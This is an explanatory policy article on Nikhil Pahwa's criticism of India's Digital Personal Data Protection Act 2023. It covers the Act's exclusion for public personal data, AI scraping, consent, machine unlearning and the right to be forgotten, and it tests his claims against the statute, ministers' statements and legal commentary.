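# Nikhil Pahwa on India's Data Protection Law and AI Training Data

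## Who Nikhil Pahwa is and how the law came about

Nikhil Pahwa is an Indian journalist and internet campaigner who founded and edits MediaNama, a publication on technology policy. He has criticised India's data protection law since its first draft in 2018. That law is now the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act), which governs what companies and public bodies may do with digital information about people. Pahwa argues that the law gives users rights but makes them ineffective through exemptions and loopholes, and that it does not deal with AI.

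Pahwa summarized his criticisms in *DPDP rules*, an interview with the Indian news site The Federal, after the government issued the detailed rules under the Act in November 2025. He called the rules a welcome but limited step. He said the government can demand user data from companies without telling the person concerned, and AI firms can copy publicly available personal data "without consequence". He also said that tax, payments and e-commerce laws weaken the right to have data deleted because they require companies to keep records for years, and that the law took so long to arrive that technology has outpaced it.

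### Pahwa's work and interests

Pahwa started MediaNama in 2008. In 2015 he led SaveTheInternet.in, a campaign that he says had over two million participants. It called for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The next year he co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation, which he chaired until 2018. He also pressed for reform of Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, and has testified three times before the parliamentary committee on information technology.

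Much of his current work is on AI. Pahwa writes in *About* that he builds products with AI agents, teaches lawyers, journalists and executives to do the same, and covers the effects of AI in his newsletter, Reasoned. He therefore approaches the data protection law as a user and seller of AI as well as a campaigner.

Pahwa has a business interest that bears directly on the subject, an advisory role at Clairva.ai, a Singapore company that deals in AI training data. The opening summary of his July 2024 curriculum vitae, *Nikhil Pahwa CV* (Pahwa, 2024), lists only one advisory role, at Saka Ventures in New York. He added the Clairva role in a later version. According to Venture Intelligence's *Venture Catalysts invests $500-K in Singapore's AI data infra startup Clairva*, the company turns raw content from India, Southeast Asia and elsewhere into licensed datasets for training AI models and robots.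 VCBacked's *Clairva* (2026), a profile in a start-up database, describes its main work as rights-cleared video for fashion, beauty and retail.

Clairva sells licensed training data, so it stands to gain if free copying from the web becomes riskier. This interest partly overlaps with Pahwa's argument that Indian law makes such copying too easy. But Clairva deals in rights to content, while the DPDP Act concerns personal data, so a stricter privacy law would help the company only indirectly. Pahwa's criticism of the law also began years before his role at Clairva appeared on his CV, and anyone can check most of it against the statute's text.

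### From the privacy judgment to the Act

India had no general privacy statute when the Supreme Court decided *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* in August 2017. A retired judge had brought the case in 2012 to challenge Aadhaar, and the government's lawyers argued that the Constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy. Nine judges held that it does. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in India* records that they located the right in Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty. The state may limit the right only through a law, for a legitimate aim, and by means necessary and proportionate to that aim.

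The Puttaswamy judgment therefore both pushed the government towards legislation and gave the courts a standard for judging any law that followed. Pahwa relies on that standard. He told The Federal that the judgment protected citizens against the state, and that a privacy law was now, ironically, enabling more surveillance. In *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), an explainer from its press office, PIB, the government cites the same judgment to defend a change that the DPDP Act makes to the Right to Information Act, the law under which citizens can ask for official records.

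Six years passed between the judgment and the Act, and two more before the rules:

- July 2018: an expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, published the Personal Data Protection Bill 2018 (the Srikrishna draft). The government had set up the committee in 2017.
- December 2019: the government introduced a revised bill in Parliament, which referred it to a joint committee of both houses.
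- August 2022: the government withdrew the bill, after the joint committee had proposed 81 amendments.
- November 2022: the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published a new and much shorter draft.
- August 2023: Parliament passed the DPDP Act, and the President gave assent on 11 August.
- January 2025: the ministry put draft rules out for comment.
- November 2025: the ministry issued the final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules (the DPDP Rules) and began to bring the Act into force.

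The 2018 and 2019 bills proposed a Data Protection Authority that could make regulations. Later texts replaced it with a weaker Data Protection Board, which hears complaints and imposes penalties but cannot make rules.

Pahwa's remark that technology outpaced the law fits the early drafts well but the Act less well. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than two weeks after the ministry published the 2022 draft, and Parliament did not vote until the following August. Chatbots trained on web text were prominent in the news for more than eight months before the vote, so timing alone cannot explain why legislators wrote no provision on AI training. The resulting framework does have some bearing on AI. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, points out that companies the government designates as "significant" data fiduciaries must exercise due diligence over their technical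 measures, including algorithmic software. This duty applies only to the designated companies and does not specify what may go into a training set.

### The terms of the law

Under the Act, personal data is any data about an individual who is identifiable by or in relation to it. Suppose a woman gives her name and address to a shopping app. She is the data principal, the person the data is about. The company behind the app is the data fiduciary, because it decides why and how to process the data. If that company rents storage from a cloud provider, the provider is a data processor, because it processes the data on the fiduciary's behalf. When the data is about a child, the term "data principal" also includes the child's parents or guardian.

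Consent is the usual basis for processing personal data. It must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given by a clear affirmative act. Before or when it asks for consent, the company must send a notice that itemises the data, states the purpose and explains how to complain. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. Consent covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. Nishith Desai Associates reads the Act's illustrations to mean that if the app needs only the woman's name for the purpose she agreed to, the company may process her name but not her address. The Act allows some processing without consent, for instance in medical emergencies, under court orders and for certain functions of the state.

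The law covers data collected in digital form or digitised later. Pahwa complains that it leaves out paper records, such as the visitors' registers kept at the gates of Indian apartment buildings. He is right about paper registers, but the Act would apply once somebody scanned the pages. The law also covers processing outside India if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India.

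Scraping is the automated copying of material from websites, often to build training data for AI models. It fits badly into this scheme of notice and consent because a company that scrapes a discussion forum has no dealings with the people who wrote there, and so has no natural occasion to notify them or ask for consent. Whether it must do so depends on the Act's exclusion for publicly available personal data. The scope of that exclusion is uncertain, according to The Week's *India's DPDP Rules 2025* (2025).

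### What is in force in December 2026

The ministry split the Act's commencement into three stages. News coverage in November 2025 still often gave the impression that the whole law had taken effect, and the government's own explainer used the phrase "full operationalisation". Taxscan, a legal news site, lists the sections that started at once, and Mynd Solution's *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* reproduces the notification that sets the later stages.

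| Start | Sections of the Act | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | 1(2), 2, 18–26, 35, 38–43, 44(1) and 44(3) | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, the government's power to make rules, the change to the Right to Information Act |
| 13 November 2026 | 6(9) and 27(1)(d) | Registration of consent managers and inquiries into breaches of their registration conditions |
| 13 May 2027 | 3–5, the rest of 6, 7–17, the rest of 27, 28–34, 36, 37 and 44(2) | Scope, notice and consent, people's rights, companies' duties, exemptions, inquiries and penalties |

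The last date comes from the ministry, as reported in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas counts from publication in the official gazette on 14 November 2025, which puts each stage one day later.

As of December 2026, people in India cannot yet use the Act to demand a copy of their data, correct it or have it erased. Companies do not yet have to notify anyone of a data breach under the Act, and no one yet faces its top penalty of ₹250 crore (roughly $30 million). Until May 2027, section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000 and the 2011 rules on security practices and sensitive personal data continue to apply.

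The DPDP Act's exclusion for public data (section 3) and its exemption for state agencies (section 17) take effect in May 2027. When Pahwa says that AI firms can scrape personal data without consequence, he is describing what the Act will permit once it applies. For now, it does not restrict scraping at all. The change to the Right to Information Act, however, is already law. *Implications of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 on Press Freedom*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, warns that this change and the lack of any exemption for journalism threaten public-interest reporting. Pahwa makes the same complaint about journalism, and as the editor of a news publication he has a direct stake in it.

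The second stage began on schedule, but before the Data Protection Board had any members. Indian companies with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore can now apply to the Board to register as consent managers, which run platforms where people can give, review and withdraw their consents to many different services. They apply through a portal that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, launched in November. The Board has existed since November 2025, but only as a legal entity. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members only on 6 May 2026. In Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026), a ministry official said that the appointments were still not final on 14 November, the day after registration opened. In late November, Verma (2026) asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was ready for the applicants.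 The lack of members does little harm to data principals for now, because the Board cannot yet hear their complaints, but it will matter a great deal if the seats are still vacant in May.

The government has also adjusted the law since the Rules came out. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covers a "removal of difficulties" order, which lets ministers fix problems in applying a new Act without going back to Parliament. The order deals with data audits and with consent for children and people with disabilities. Children's consent is one of Pahwa's grievances. He thinks that requiring a parent's approval for everyone under 18 is impractical in homes where the child is the main internet user, and that the government should have amended the Act instead of trying to repair it through rules.

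### What he welcomes, and the unpublished submissions

Pahwa gives the Rules some credit. He told The Federal that users were getting basic rights for the first time, including mandatory breach notices, correction of inaccurate data, clearer norms for deleting data after a service ends, grievance channels, and the option to nominate someone to access their account after death.

The official account supports most of this. According to PIB, a company that suffers a breach must tell every affected person without delay, in plain language, what happened, what the effects may be and what it is doing about them. It must answer requests for access, correction or erasure within ninety days. Pahwa slightly overstates what nomination allows. The nominee may exercise the data principal's rights under the Act, such as asking for a copy of the data or for its removal, which is not the same as logging in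 to a dead relative's account.

He is much harsher about how the government made the rules. He says the consultation lacked transparency because the ministry did not publish the submissions, though he believes the government's own policy on pre-legislative consultation required it to. He saw the same pattern in the consultations on a broadcasting bill. When people filed Right to Information requests, he says, the government asked contributors whether it could publish their submissions, and he thinks this weakened the spirit of the Right to Information Act. This last complaint is the weakest, because Section 11 of the Act requires officials to consult a third party before releasing material which that party supplied in confidence. Asking contributors looks evasive only if the submissions should have been public from the start.

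Moneylife's *DPDP Rules Are Too Little, Too Vague and Too Late* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation also objected to the consultation process, but Pahwa co-founded that organisation, so its agreement is not much of an independent check. The government points to the 6,915 inputs that PIB says the ministry received and the consultations it held in seven cities, from Delhi to Guwahati. PIB says these contributions "played a key role in shaping the final Rules". That may well be true, but Pahwa's complaint is that outsiders cannot see the submissions. Without them, nobody outside the ministry can trace a change between the January draft and the November text to the company, department or citizens' group that asked for it.

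## Publicly available personal data and AI training

Pahwa's complaint about AI rests on one clause of the DPDP Act, the exclusion for public data in Section 3(c)(ii). Under *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), personal data falls outside the law if the data principal, or anyone whom an Indian law obliges to publish it, has made it public or caused it to become public. The statute gives the example of a woman who puts personal data about herself on social media while blogging her views, in which case "the provisions of this Act shall not apply".

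Whether the clause applies depends on who published the data, not on who copies it afterwards or why, so a recruiter and an AI developer have the same freedom to copy it. Even Meta, which owns Instagram, seems to be able to use a public Instagram post outside the Act, because nothing in the clause limits the exemption to third parties.

### How public data left the law

The exclusion was new in 2023. All three earlier texts kept public data inside the law and relaxed the consent requirement for it.

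| Text | Treatment of public personal data | Duties that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Srikrishna draft, 2018, clause 17 | The regulator could allow processing without consent as a "reasonable purpose" | Safeguards set by the regulator, notice unless it waived this, access and correction |
| 2019 bill, clause 14 | The same, with search engines added to the list of purposes | The same, plus erasure of data no longer needed |
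| November 2022 draft, clause 8(8) | The law presumed consent, on public interest grounds | Security, accuracy, breach notices, limits on retention |
| DPDP Act, 2023, section 3(c)(ii) | Outside the law if the person published it or a law required publication | None under the Act |

A copy of *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019) marked with its changes from the 2018 Srikrishna draft shows how both versions treated public data. Before allowing any use of it, the Data Protection Authority would have had to weigh five factors, including the effect on people's rights and what they would reasonably expect in the context, and then set safeguards. A company that obtained data from somewhere other than the person would have had to notify her and name its source, unless the Authority decided that notice would defeat the purpose. The 2018 draft did not let the Authority extend this permission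 to sensitive data, such as caste, health and religious belief.

The 2022 draft was looser. It "deemed" people to have consented to the processing of their public data, according to the comparison with the final bill in Solanki's *Analysis of the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* (2023). The digital rights group Access Now objected in its *Submission on the Draft Digital Data Protection Bill, 2022* that someone might share information offline, see it published online without her agreement, and then find that the law presumed her consent. A company that used public data would still have had to secure it and stop keeping it once it had served its purpose.

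The ministry took public data out of the law some time between November 2022 and July 2023. *Citizens' Data Security and Privacy* (2023), which the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented to Parliament on 1 August, includes the exclusion in its summary of the revised bill. According to that summary, the ministry had revisited the draft after feedback from the public, "stakeholders" and other ministries. The ministry kept the comments private, as it later did with those on the Rules. An opposition member of Parliament criticised this secrecy in *Data Protection Act*, a column in The Indian Express that August. It is therefore unclear who asked for the exclusion, or whether AI was a factor.

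### Pahwa's argument

Pahwa has made the case in pieces since 2023. Put together, his remarks form an argument in four steps:

1. The Act does not cover personal data that is publicly available.
2. AI companies collect such data from the open web.
3. They therefore need no consent, owe no notice and have no duty to erase.
4. A person whose data ends up in a training set has no remedy.

Pahwa first argued on national security grounds, telling the Indian Express columnist a week after the Act received assent that the exclusion had created a "massive national security risk". He said it left citizens with no protection against profiling by third parties and legalised the kind of profiling that a Chinese company, Zhenhua Data Information Technology, had done for the Chinese government. The newspaper had reported on Zhenhua in 2020.

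By November 2025 Pahwa had turned his attention to AI. In his interview with The Federal about the Rules, his main example of a privacy harm that the law fails to address was scraping by AI firms. He made the point again in February 2026 on a panel about AI and privacy at India Today's AI summit (India Today, 2026). His example there was Clearview AI, an American company that trained facial recognition models on material scraped from social media. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, who spoke before him, interpreted the Act the same way.

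At the same event, Pahwa said that AI companies had violated privacy by scraping without permission and had "ignored the law" while building their models. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument. If the Act excludes public data, a company that copies such data does not break it, and in any case the Act did not exist when the first chatbots came out. He probably means that scraping is a wrong that Indian data protection law fails to recognise.

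The Zhenhua example has a different problem, which is that the Act covers foreign companies only when they serve people in India. A Chinese contractor that profiles Indians for its own government and sells nothing in India would fall outside it even if Parliament removed the public-data exclusion. The 2022 draft would have covered such a company because it also applied to foreign firms that profiled people in India, but Solanki notes that the 2023 text dropped this provision. Pahwa's security warning would have been stronger if he had directed it at that change. The same limit matters for AI training, where the law firm JSA (2024) warns of enforcement problems if a foreign company profiles Indians only to train models that it does not offer in India.

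However, the exclusion allows companies in India, and foreign companies that serve Indian users, to build profiles from what people post about themselves. Most large AI developers are foreign companies that serve Indian users.

### What the exclusion covers

The first step of the argument is broader than the text. Suppose that a scraper finds three things about the same woman.

The first is her own public post about a new job, with a photograph of herself. She published it, so the Act does not apply and an AI developer can copy it without telling her.

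The second is a photo of her at a wedding, which a friend has put on an open account. The friend is not the data principal for the woman's face, and no law requires the friend to publish the photo. The friend may post it because the Act also exempts what individuals do for personal or domestic purposes, but that exemption does not cover a company that copies the picture. The company would need the woman's consent or one of the "legitimate uses" listed in Section 7, such as a medical emergency, and none of these fits commercial AI training. However, if she asked her friend to post the photo, the company could argue that she "caused" it to become public.

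The third is a declaration of her assets, which the law requires an official to publish because she is standing for election. The Act does not apply to this either, even though she had no real say in whether it was published.

So the law does protect some personal data that anyone can find online. Besides the friend's photo, this includes a phone number leaked by a hacker and a rumour about her on somebody else's blog. Pahwa's summary that public personal data "is not protected" is accurate only for the job post and the declaration. The same distinction affects his Clearview example, since a collection of faces from social media contains many pictures that people posted of others.

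This protection may do little in practice. A scraper collects all of these items together and usually cannot tell who agreed to what. The woman is unlikely to find out that the wedding photo was scraped. Even if she does, Sections 11 and 12 let her demand a summary of her data, or its erasure, only from a company to which she previously gave consent. A company that scraped the photo without asking would have broken the Act, and she could complain to the Data Protection Board, but she could not demand either from that company. Pahwa's third step is therefore sounder than his first. Deleting the exclusion would not by itself give people a right to have scraped data erased.

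A company might also rely on the research exemption in Section 17(2)(b). Under it, none of the Act applies to processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided that the company follows prescribed standards and does not use the data to make a decision about a particular person. An AI developer could argue that training a general model counts as research. Nobody has tested this argument yet because the section is not in force.

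Much else about the exclusion is unclear. As Law School Policy Review (2026) points out, the Rules do not define "made publicly available" or deal with scraping, platform defaults or revocability. If an app sets new accounts to public and the woman never changes the setting, it is arguable whether she made her posts public. The Rules also do not settle what happens to a scraper's copy when she deletes the original. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers data that a company derives from a public post. If a recognition system computes a numerical template of her face from a photograph she published, a court could decide that the template falls under the Act because she did not publish it.

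Most lawyers who have written about the clause nonetheless see a large gap. JSA reads the clause as allowing "unrestricted use" of public data for training AI models, including through scraping. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* compares it with Singapore's law, which drops the consent requirement for public data but still covers that data. *Looking beyond individual privacy*, on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, argues, much as Pahwa does, that the Act leaves much of people's digital footprint unprotected at a time of mass scraping. The business adviser India Briefing is more cautious, telling companies to record how each dataset became public and why the exclusion applies, and not to assume that everything online qualifies.

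### What ministers told Parliament

The government has given Parliament a very different account. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house in August 2024 that companies need consent to scrape public user data, according to *Scraping public data in India*, an article by the lawyer Ayush Sahay for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Prasada repeated this in a written answer on 7 February 2025, when a member asked how the government would stop social media companies from misusing scraped data to train AI. The answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025), says that the Act's duties apply to organisations that process personal data, "including web scraping of publicly available user data", and that these duties include obtaining consent for specified purposes. It does not mention Section 3(c)(ii).

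Prasada and Pahwa cannot both be right about the woman's job post, and the text supports Pahwa. The duty to obtain consent comes from Section 4 of the Act, so if the Act does not apply to the post, the developer needs no consent. A government lawyer might argue from the opening words of Section 3, "Subject to the provisions of this Act", that the consent duty overrides the exclusion. But then the exclusion would have no effect, and the Act's own illustration about the blogger would be wrong. Prasada's answer is correct for the friend's photo and the leaked phone number, but the question was about public user data in general.

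Other lawyers have reached the same conclusion. McDonald writes in *Legality of data scraping under Indian law* that the government's position does not account for the exclusion, and Sahay writes that the statute and the official stance "simply do not align".

Prasada also relied on Section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computer systems. This is the best answer to Pahwa's fourth step, since it would offer a remedy outside the DPDP Act. But Sahay objects that the section does not cover scraping pages that are open to everyone. A website could instead sue a scraper for breaking its terms of use, although McDonald notes that Indian courts have not yet decided whether such terms are enforceable. Either way, the claim would usually belong to the website, not to the person whose data was scraped.

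Later statements have made the official position harder to follow. In December 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the lower house that the Act covers all AI apps and models, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*. AI companies have no general exemption, so a chatbot company that stores its users' private messages will have to comply, but the minister's statement does not settle how the Act treats scraped public posts. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee published a Home Ministry submission defending security agencies' scraping of public pages and social media posts. The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry* reports the ministry's claim that this breaches nobody's privacy because the sources are public and the agencies do not collect personal data. But a post under someone's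 name is personal data as the Act defines it. The agencies may have other legal grounds for the scraping, but the Home Ministry's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Prasada's.

### What the industry wants

Meta reads the clause much as Pahwa does, and welcomes it. Pandey (2025), in *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data*, reported for MediaNama on a speech by Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta. The company hopes that the exclusion and provisions of India's copyright law will make the country a friendly place to train AI models. That hope would make little sense if developers needed consent from everyone whose posts they scraped.

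The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, thinks the exclusion is too narrow. In August 2025 it asked the ministry to amend the Act so that companies could freely use public personal data to train and fine-tune AI models. According to Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules* (2025), it mainly argued that developers cannot practically check whether people shared all of this data voluntarily. IAMAI is right about the difficulty, and its request is good evidence that Pahwa's short form is too broad, because the industry would not need to ask if it could already use all public data freely.

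Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* reported that two of the association's members, the telecom company Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment, held views that differed from the association's. *IAMAI Bats For DPDP Act's Exemption For AI Training* (Bansal, 2025) argued that IAMAI's appeal to competition with the US and China avoided deeper questions, but it appeared in MediaNama, Pahwa's own publication, so it is hardly an independent source.

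The government could give the industry much of what it wants without going back to Parliament. Section 17(5) lets it declare, by notification, that any provision of the Act does not apply to a company or class of companies for a set period. It can use this power for five years from commencement, which the Act counts separately for each provision. Section 17 starts in May 2027, so the power should last until May 2032. Sahay suggests using it to give start-ups and researchers temporary relief, on condition that they keep data secure and limit what they use it for. The section does not require these conditions. A notification could therefore also free AI developers from the duty to get consent for the friend's photo, which would make Pahwa's short form close to true.

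### The cost of a narrower exclusion

Parliament could answer Pahwa's criticism by deleting Section 3(c)(ii), but this would harm people he wants to protect, such as reporters. A reporter who quotes a politician's public post, or compares the published asset declarations of a hundred candidates, is processing personal data and would generally need each person's consent without the exclusion.

The 2018 draft avoided this problem with a separate exemption for journalism. PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018* explains that journalists would have been free of most obligations but would still have had to process data fairly and keep it secure. PRS, which analyses bills for legislators, doubted whether such a broad exemption was necessary and proportionate, as the Puttaswamy judgment requires. The final Act has no journalism exemption. Pahwa told The Federal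 that its absence from the Rules could affect investigative reporting. He has a point, because investigations often depend on leaked documents and on what other people say about the subject, which the exclusion does not cover, but the omission lies in the Act rather than the Rules. Ministers could give news organisations temporary relief under Section 17(5), but this would be at the discretion of the government those organisations report on.

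Researchers have more protection because the exemption in Section 17(2)(b) would survive, but they would still face uncertainty. Sahay describes a civic technology group that wanted to build a multilingual model to answer questions about debates in India's lower house and in the assembly that drafted the Constitution. The sources were publicly available, but the group could not be sure that using them was lawful. He argues that a strict consent rule would favour large companies that can afford to license data.

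A compromise would keep public data under the law and lift only the consent requirement, as Singapore does. Developers would not need permission from millions of people, but they would have to secure the data and could face a complaint if they misused it. This would meet most of Pahwa's criticism and be much less burdensome than deleting the exemption for public data, provided that Parliament also restored an exemption for journalism and extended the right of erasure to data collected without consent. The 2018 approach would be harder to revive because it depended on a regulator that could write safeguards, a power the Data Protection Board lacks.

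Parliament could also pass a separate law. The exclusion limits only the DPDP Act, so an AI law could require developers to disclose what public data they train on, or to honour objections, without amending Section 3(c)(ii). The IT minister suggested an AI law in June 2026, but that proposal did not change the exclusion or place any duty on developers.

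## Consent, choice and data that cannot be removed from a model

Pahwa has objected to the law's treatment of consent since July 2018, when the Srikrishna committee submitted its draft. The Quint's *Experts React to Data Protection Bill* called his criticism the "most scathing" of those it covered. It listed data ownership, control, consent and notice as the subjects of his criticism, but did not give his reasons.

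Other critics raised similar points in more detail. MediaNama's *How the data protection bill measures up to civil society expectations* (2018), an unsigned comparison, found the draft's consent requirements stringent but criticised it for not making people the sole owners of their data. SFLC.in wanted the bill to state that the data principal owns the data. No later version of the law did so, and ownership might not have helped people much against AI companies, because someone who had sold her data would have a weaker claim to get it back than someone who can withdraw her consent.

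According to Firstpost's *Data Protection Bill series*, the committee's report acknowledged that notice and consent on the internet were broken, because people click through take-it-or-leave-it contracts without meaningful choice. The committee still kept consent as the basis of the draft.

### Consent as a real choice

On the India Today panel in February 2026, Pahwa explained what he means by choice by describing a blood test he had gone for about a year earlier. The form asked him to let the company use his data to train its AI. When he objected, someone asked whether he didn't want to give his data to "serve humanity". He accepted that such training could help discover drugs, but said the data was highly personal and nobody should force him to hand it over. He compared this to having to give his Aadhaar number to get his child into school.

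The school example is stronger because a parent who refuses may lose the place, whereas Pahwa could apparently refuse the AI clause with no more than an awkward conversation. The Act should help in both cases once its consent provisions start in May 2027. A laboratory would have to name AI training as a purpose in its notice, and it should not be able to make a blood test conditional on agreeing to AI training, because the test doesn't require it. But nothing in the Act stops staff from appealing to a patient's conscience. The Act also lacks the special category for sensitive data that earlier bills included, so it gives a blood result no more protection than an email address.

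Pahwa made a similar complaint on behalf of news publishers. He said they have no real choice because Google requires them to give up their content for AI training if they want search traffic. This is only partly right. Since September 2023, Google has let websites refuse the use of their pages to train its Gemini models without dropping out of search. His complaint is stronger for the AI features in search, which that setting did not cover. Even if publishers could refuse all AI training, the people named in their articles would still have no say.

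### Children's consent and consent managers

Pahwa wants people to have more choice, but he thinks the law will require consent too often. He told The Federal that parents of under-18s would face constant requests. He said that even opening a news website could require approval and that children may lie about their age.

Pahwa's example of a news website is plausible. Section 9 requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company processes any personal data about a child, and many news sites collect some from every visitor. He is probably also right about children lying about their age. The Rules explain how a company should check that the parent is an adult, but their worked examples begin with a child who admits to being a child. However, the government has more power to ease the consent requirement than Pahwa suggests. The Rules already exempt schools, clinics and a few other services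 for limited purposes, and Section 9(5) lets the government lower the age limit for a company whose handling of children's data is "verifiably safe".

Consent managers could reduce the number of separate requests by handling many services in one place. Pahwa thinks they do not belong in a privacy law because they make data sharing easier. He compares them to account aggregators, licensed companies that already move financial records between banks, lenders and insurers at a customer's request. He warns that companies can combine such records to infer a person's lifestyle without asking her.

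There is a good argument against Pahwa's worry. Someone who has forgotten which twenty apps hold her data can withdraw consent more easily from a single screen, and the Rules bar a consent manager from reading the data it passes on. An inference about an identifiable person is also personal data, so a lender that uses bank records to guess at her drinking habits would need a legal basis. Pahwa's worry is more convincing as a prediction about the volume of data collected, because companies will ask for more when it is easy to obtain.

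The government wants more data to flow to AI developers. In October 2026, the IT ministry launched a handbook on its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture for AI training, which Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) describes as a way to share data securely.

### Safeguards before training

Pahwa's most important argument about consent is that withdrawing it after a model has been trained is too late. In November 2025 he told The Federal that AI models trained on personal data cannot easily be "untrained", which raises practical questions about the right to erasure. By February he went further, saying that once a company has trained a language model on someone's data, "it's impossible to undo it", and the model might reveal that data to anyone who asks. Developers must therefore put safeguards in place before they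 start training.

This led to an argument on the panel between Pahwa and Professor Ramakrishnan, who works on BharatGen, an IIT Bombay-led project to build models for Indian languages. Ramakrishnan had described how his team checks licences, keeps lists of permitted and forbidden sources, and records where its data came from. On medical applications, he said machine learning designers could not be expected to build in all the right safeguards without healthcare experts working with them. Pahwa interrupted to ask why not, and accused AI developers of scraping the web first and promising to follow the law afterwards.

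Pahwa seems to have misheard Ramakrishnan, who was asking for doctors to help design medical software. Ramakrishnan later said he agreed that developers must apply their policies from the first byte. His account of BharatGen supports Pahwa's argument, since it suggests that at least one developer can check its sources before training. It is less clear that the same method would work for a company that wants to copy most of the web.

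### Whether a model can forget

An engineer can find and delete a patient's record in a database, but cannot do the same in a neural network trained on that record. As two law students explain in an essay for SCC Online (2026), training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters a little at a time, and each record contributes to many of them. No particular parameter holds the patient's blood result for an engineer to delete.

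Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a record's influence anyway. The essay describes three main approaches:

- Full retraining: the developer deletes the record and trains a new model from the beginning. This works by definition, but for a large model it is often far too expensive to do for one person.
- Sharded training: the developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. With ten equal parts, an erasure request means retraining one model on a tenth of the data.
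- Approximate unlearning: the developer adjusts the finished model to weaken the record's influence. This is cheaper, but it may leave traces behind or make the model worse.

A company can remove personal data from a model by retraining the model without it, or can stop using the model altogether. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. India's Data Protection Board will be able to issue binding directions from May 2027, though the Act does not say whether these can cover trained models.

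Pahwa's November wording is much easier to defend. The patient has no practical way to get her data out of a large model already in use, and she cannot check the company's claim if it says it has removed the data. DSCI's *From Acquittal to Anonymity* (2026), an article from an Indian data protection industry body, says that no reliable or verifiable standard for unlearning exists. It also says it is unclear whether the duty would fall on the company that built the model, the one that runs it or the one that distributes it.

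The students propose a cryptographic solution. Before training, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint of every record and deposit a summary of all the fingerprints with a trusted third party. After an erasure request, it would retrain the model and produce a mathematical proof that the new dataset leaves the record out, without revealing the rest of the data. Producing such a proof often takes several times as much computation as the training, and researchers have tried it only on fairly small models. The proof would also miss a slightly reworded copy of the same information, because that copy has a different fingerprint.

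Both this scheme and sharded training have to be set up before training begins, so the research supports Pahwa's demand for early safeguards, even though it contradicts his reason for it.

Another approach is to control the model's output without changing the model. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argues in the firm's *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (2026) that the right to be forgotten will depend less on deleting data at its source than on stopping AI systems from reproducing or inferring personal information after a valid request. Filtering a chatbot's answers is much cheaper than retraining, and it deals with the harm most people would notice. But the information stays in the model, and if the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the filter.

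### The Delhi High Court's ruling

Indian courts have started to recognise a right to be forgotten without waiting for the Act. In *Laksh Vir Singh Yadav* (2026), the Delhi High Court dealt with more than thirty petitions, mostly from people who had been acquitted or involved in private disputes. Old case records still came up in searches for their names. The court based the right on the constitutional protection of privacy and, as DSCI explains, provided two remedies. De-indexing requires a search engine to remove the record from results for the person's name. Masking replaces the name in the public copy of the judgment, while the court keeps the original. The court would not ordinarily grant either in cases involving offences against women or children, or breaches of public trust.

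The court's right covers people whom the Act's consent-based right of erasure leaves out, since nobody consents to appearing in a criminal judgment. But the ruling deals with search results and does not address personal data already inside language models. If an acquitted man wins an order and a search engine drops the link to his case, a chatbot trained on text about the charge could still mention it, perhaps without mentioning the acquittal. Masking his name in the judgment would at least keep it out of later models that train on the corrected version.

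The Supreme Court's draft rules on AI in courts come closer to what Pahwa wants. They would forbid retraining AI models on court data without approval and require personal data to be anonymised. But they would bind only people and bodies within the court system, and they do not address existing models.

### Records that companies must keep

The record-keeping laws that Pahwa complains about limit even ordinary deletion. He points out that every extra year of storage gives hackers another chance to steal the data. The Act does not require erasure where another law requires retention, and the Rules add a general requirement to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year.

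Pahwa is right that letting companies keep records required by law weakens erasure, but this does not let them freely train models on those records. A shop that must keep an invoice for the tax authorities may keep it for that purpose, but needs consent or some other legal basis to train a model on it. Suppose, however, that a laboratory trains a model in June with a patient's consent and she withdraws it in July. Under Section 6, her withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful. The laboratory must stop processing her data and erase it, but the Act leaves a gap for AI because it does not define whether "erase" includes the model.

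### Companies that scraped early

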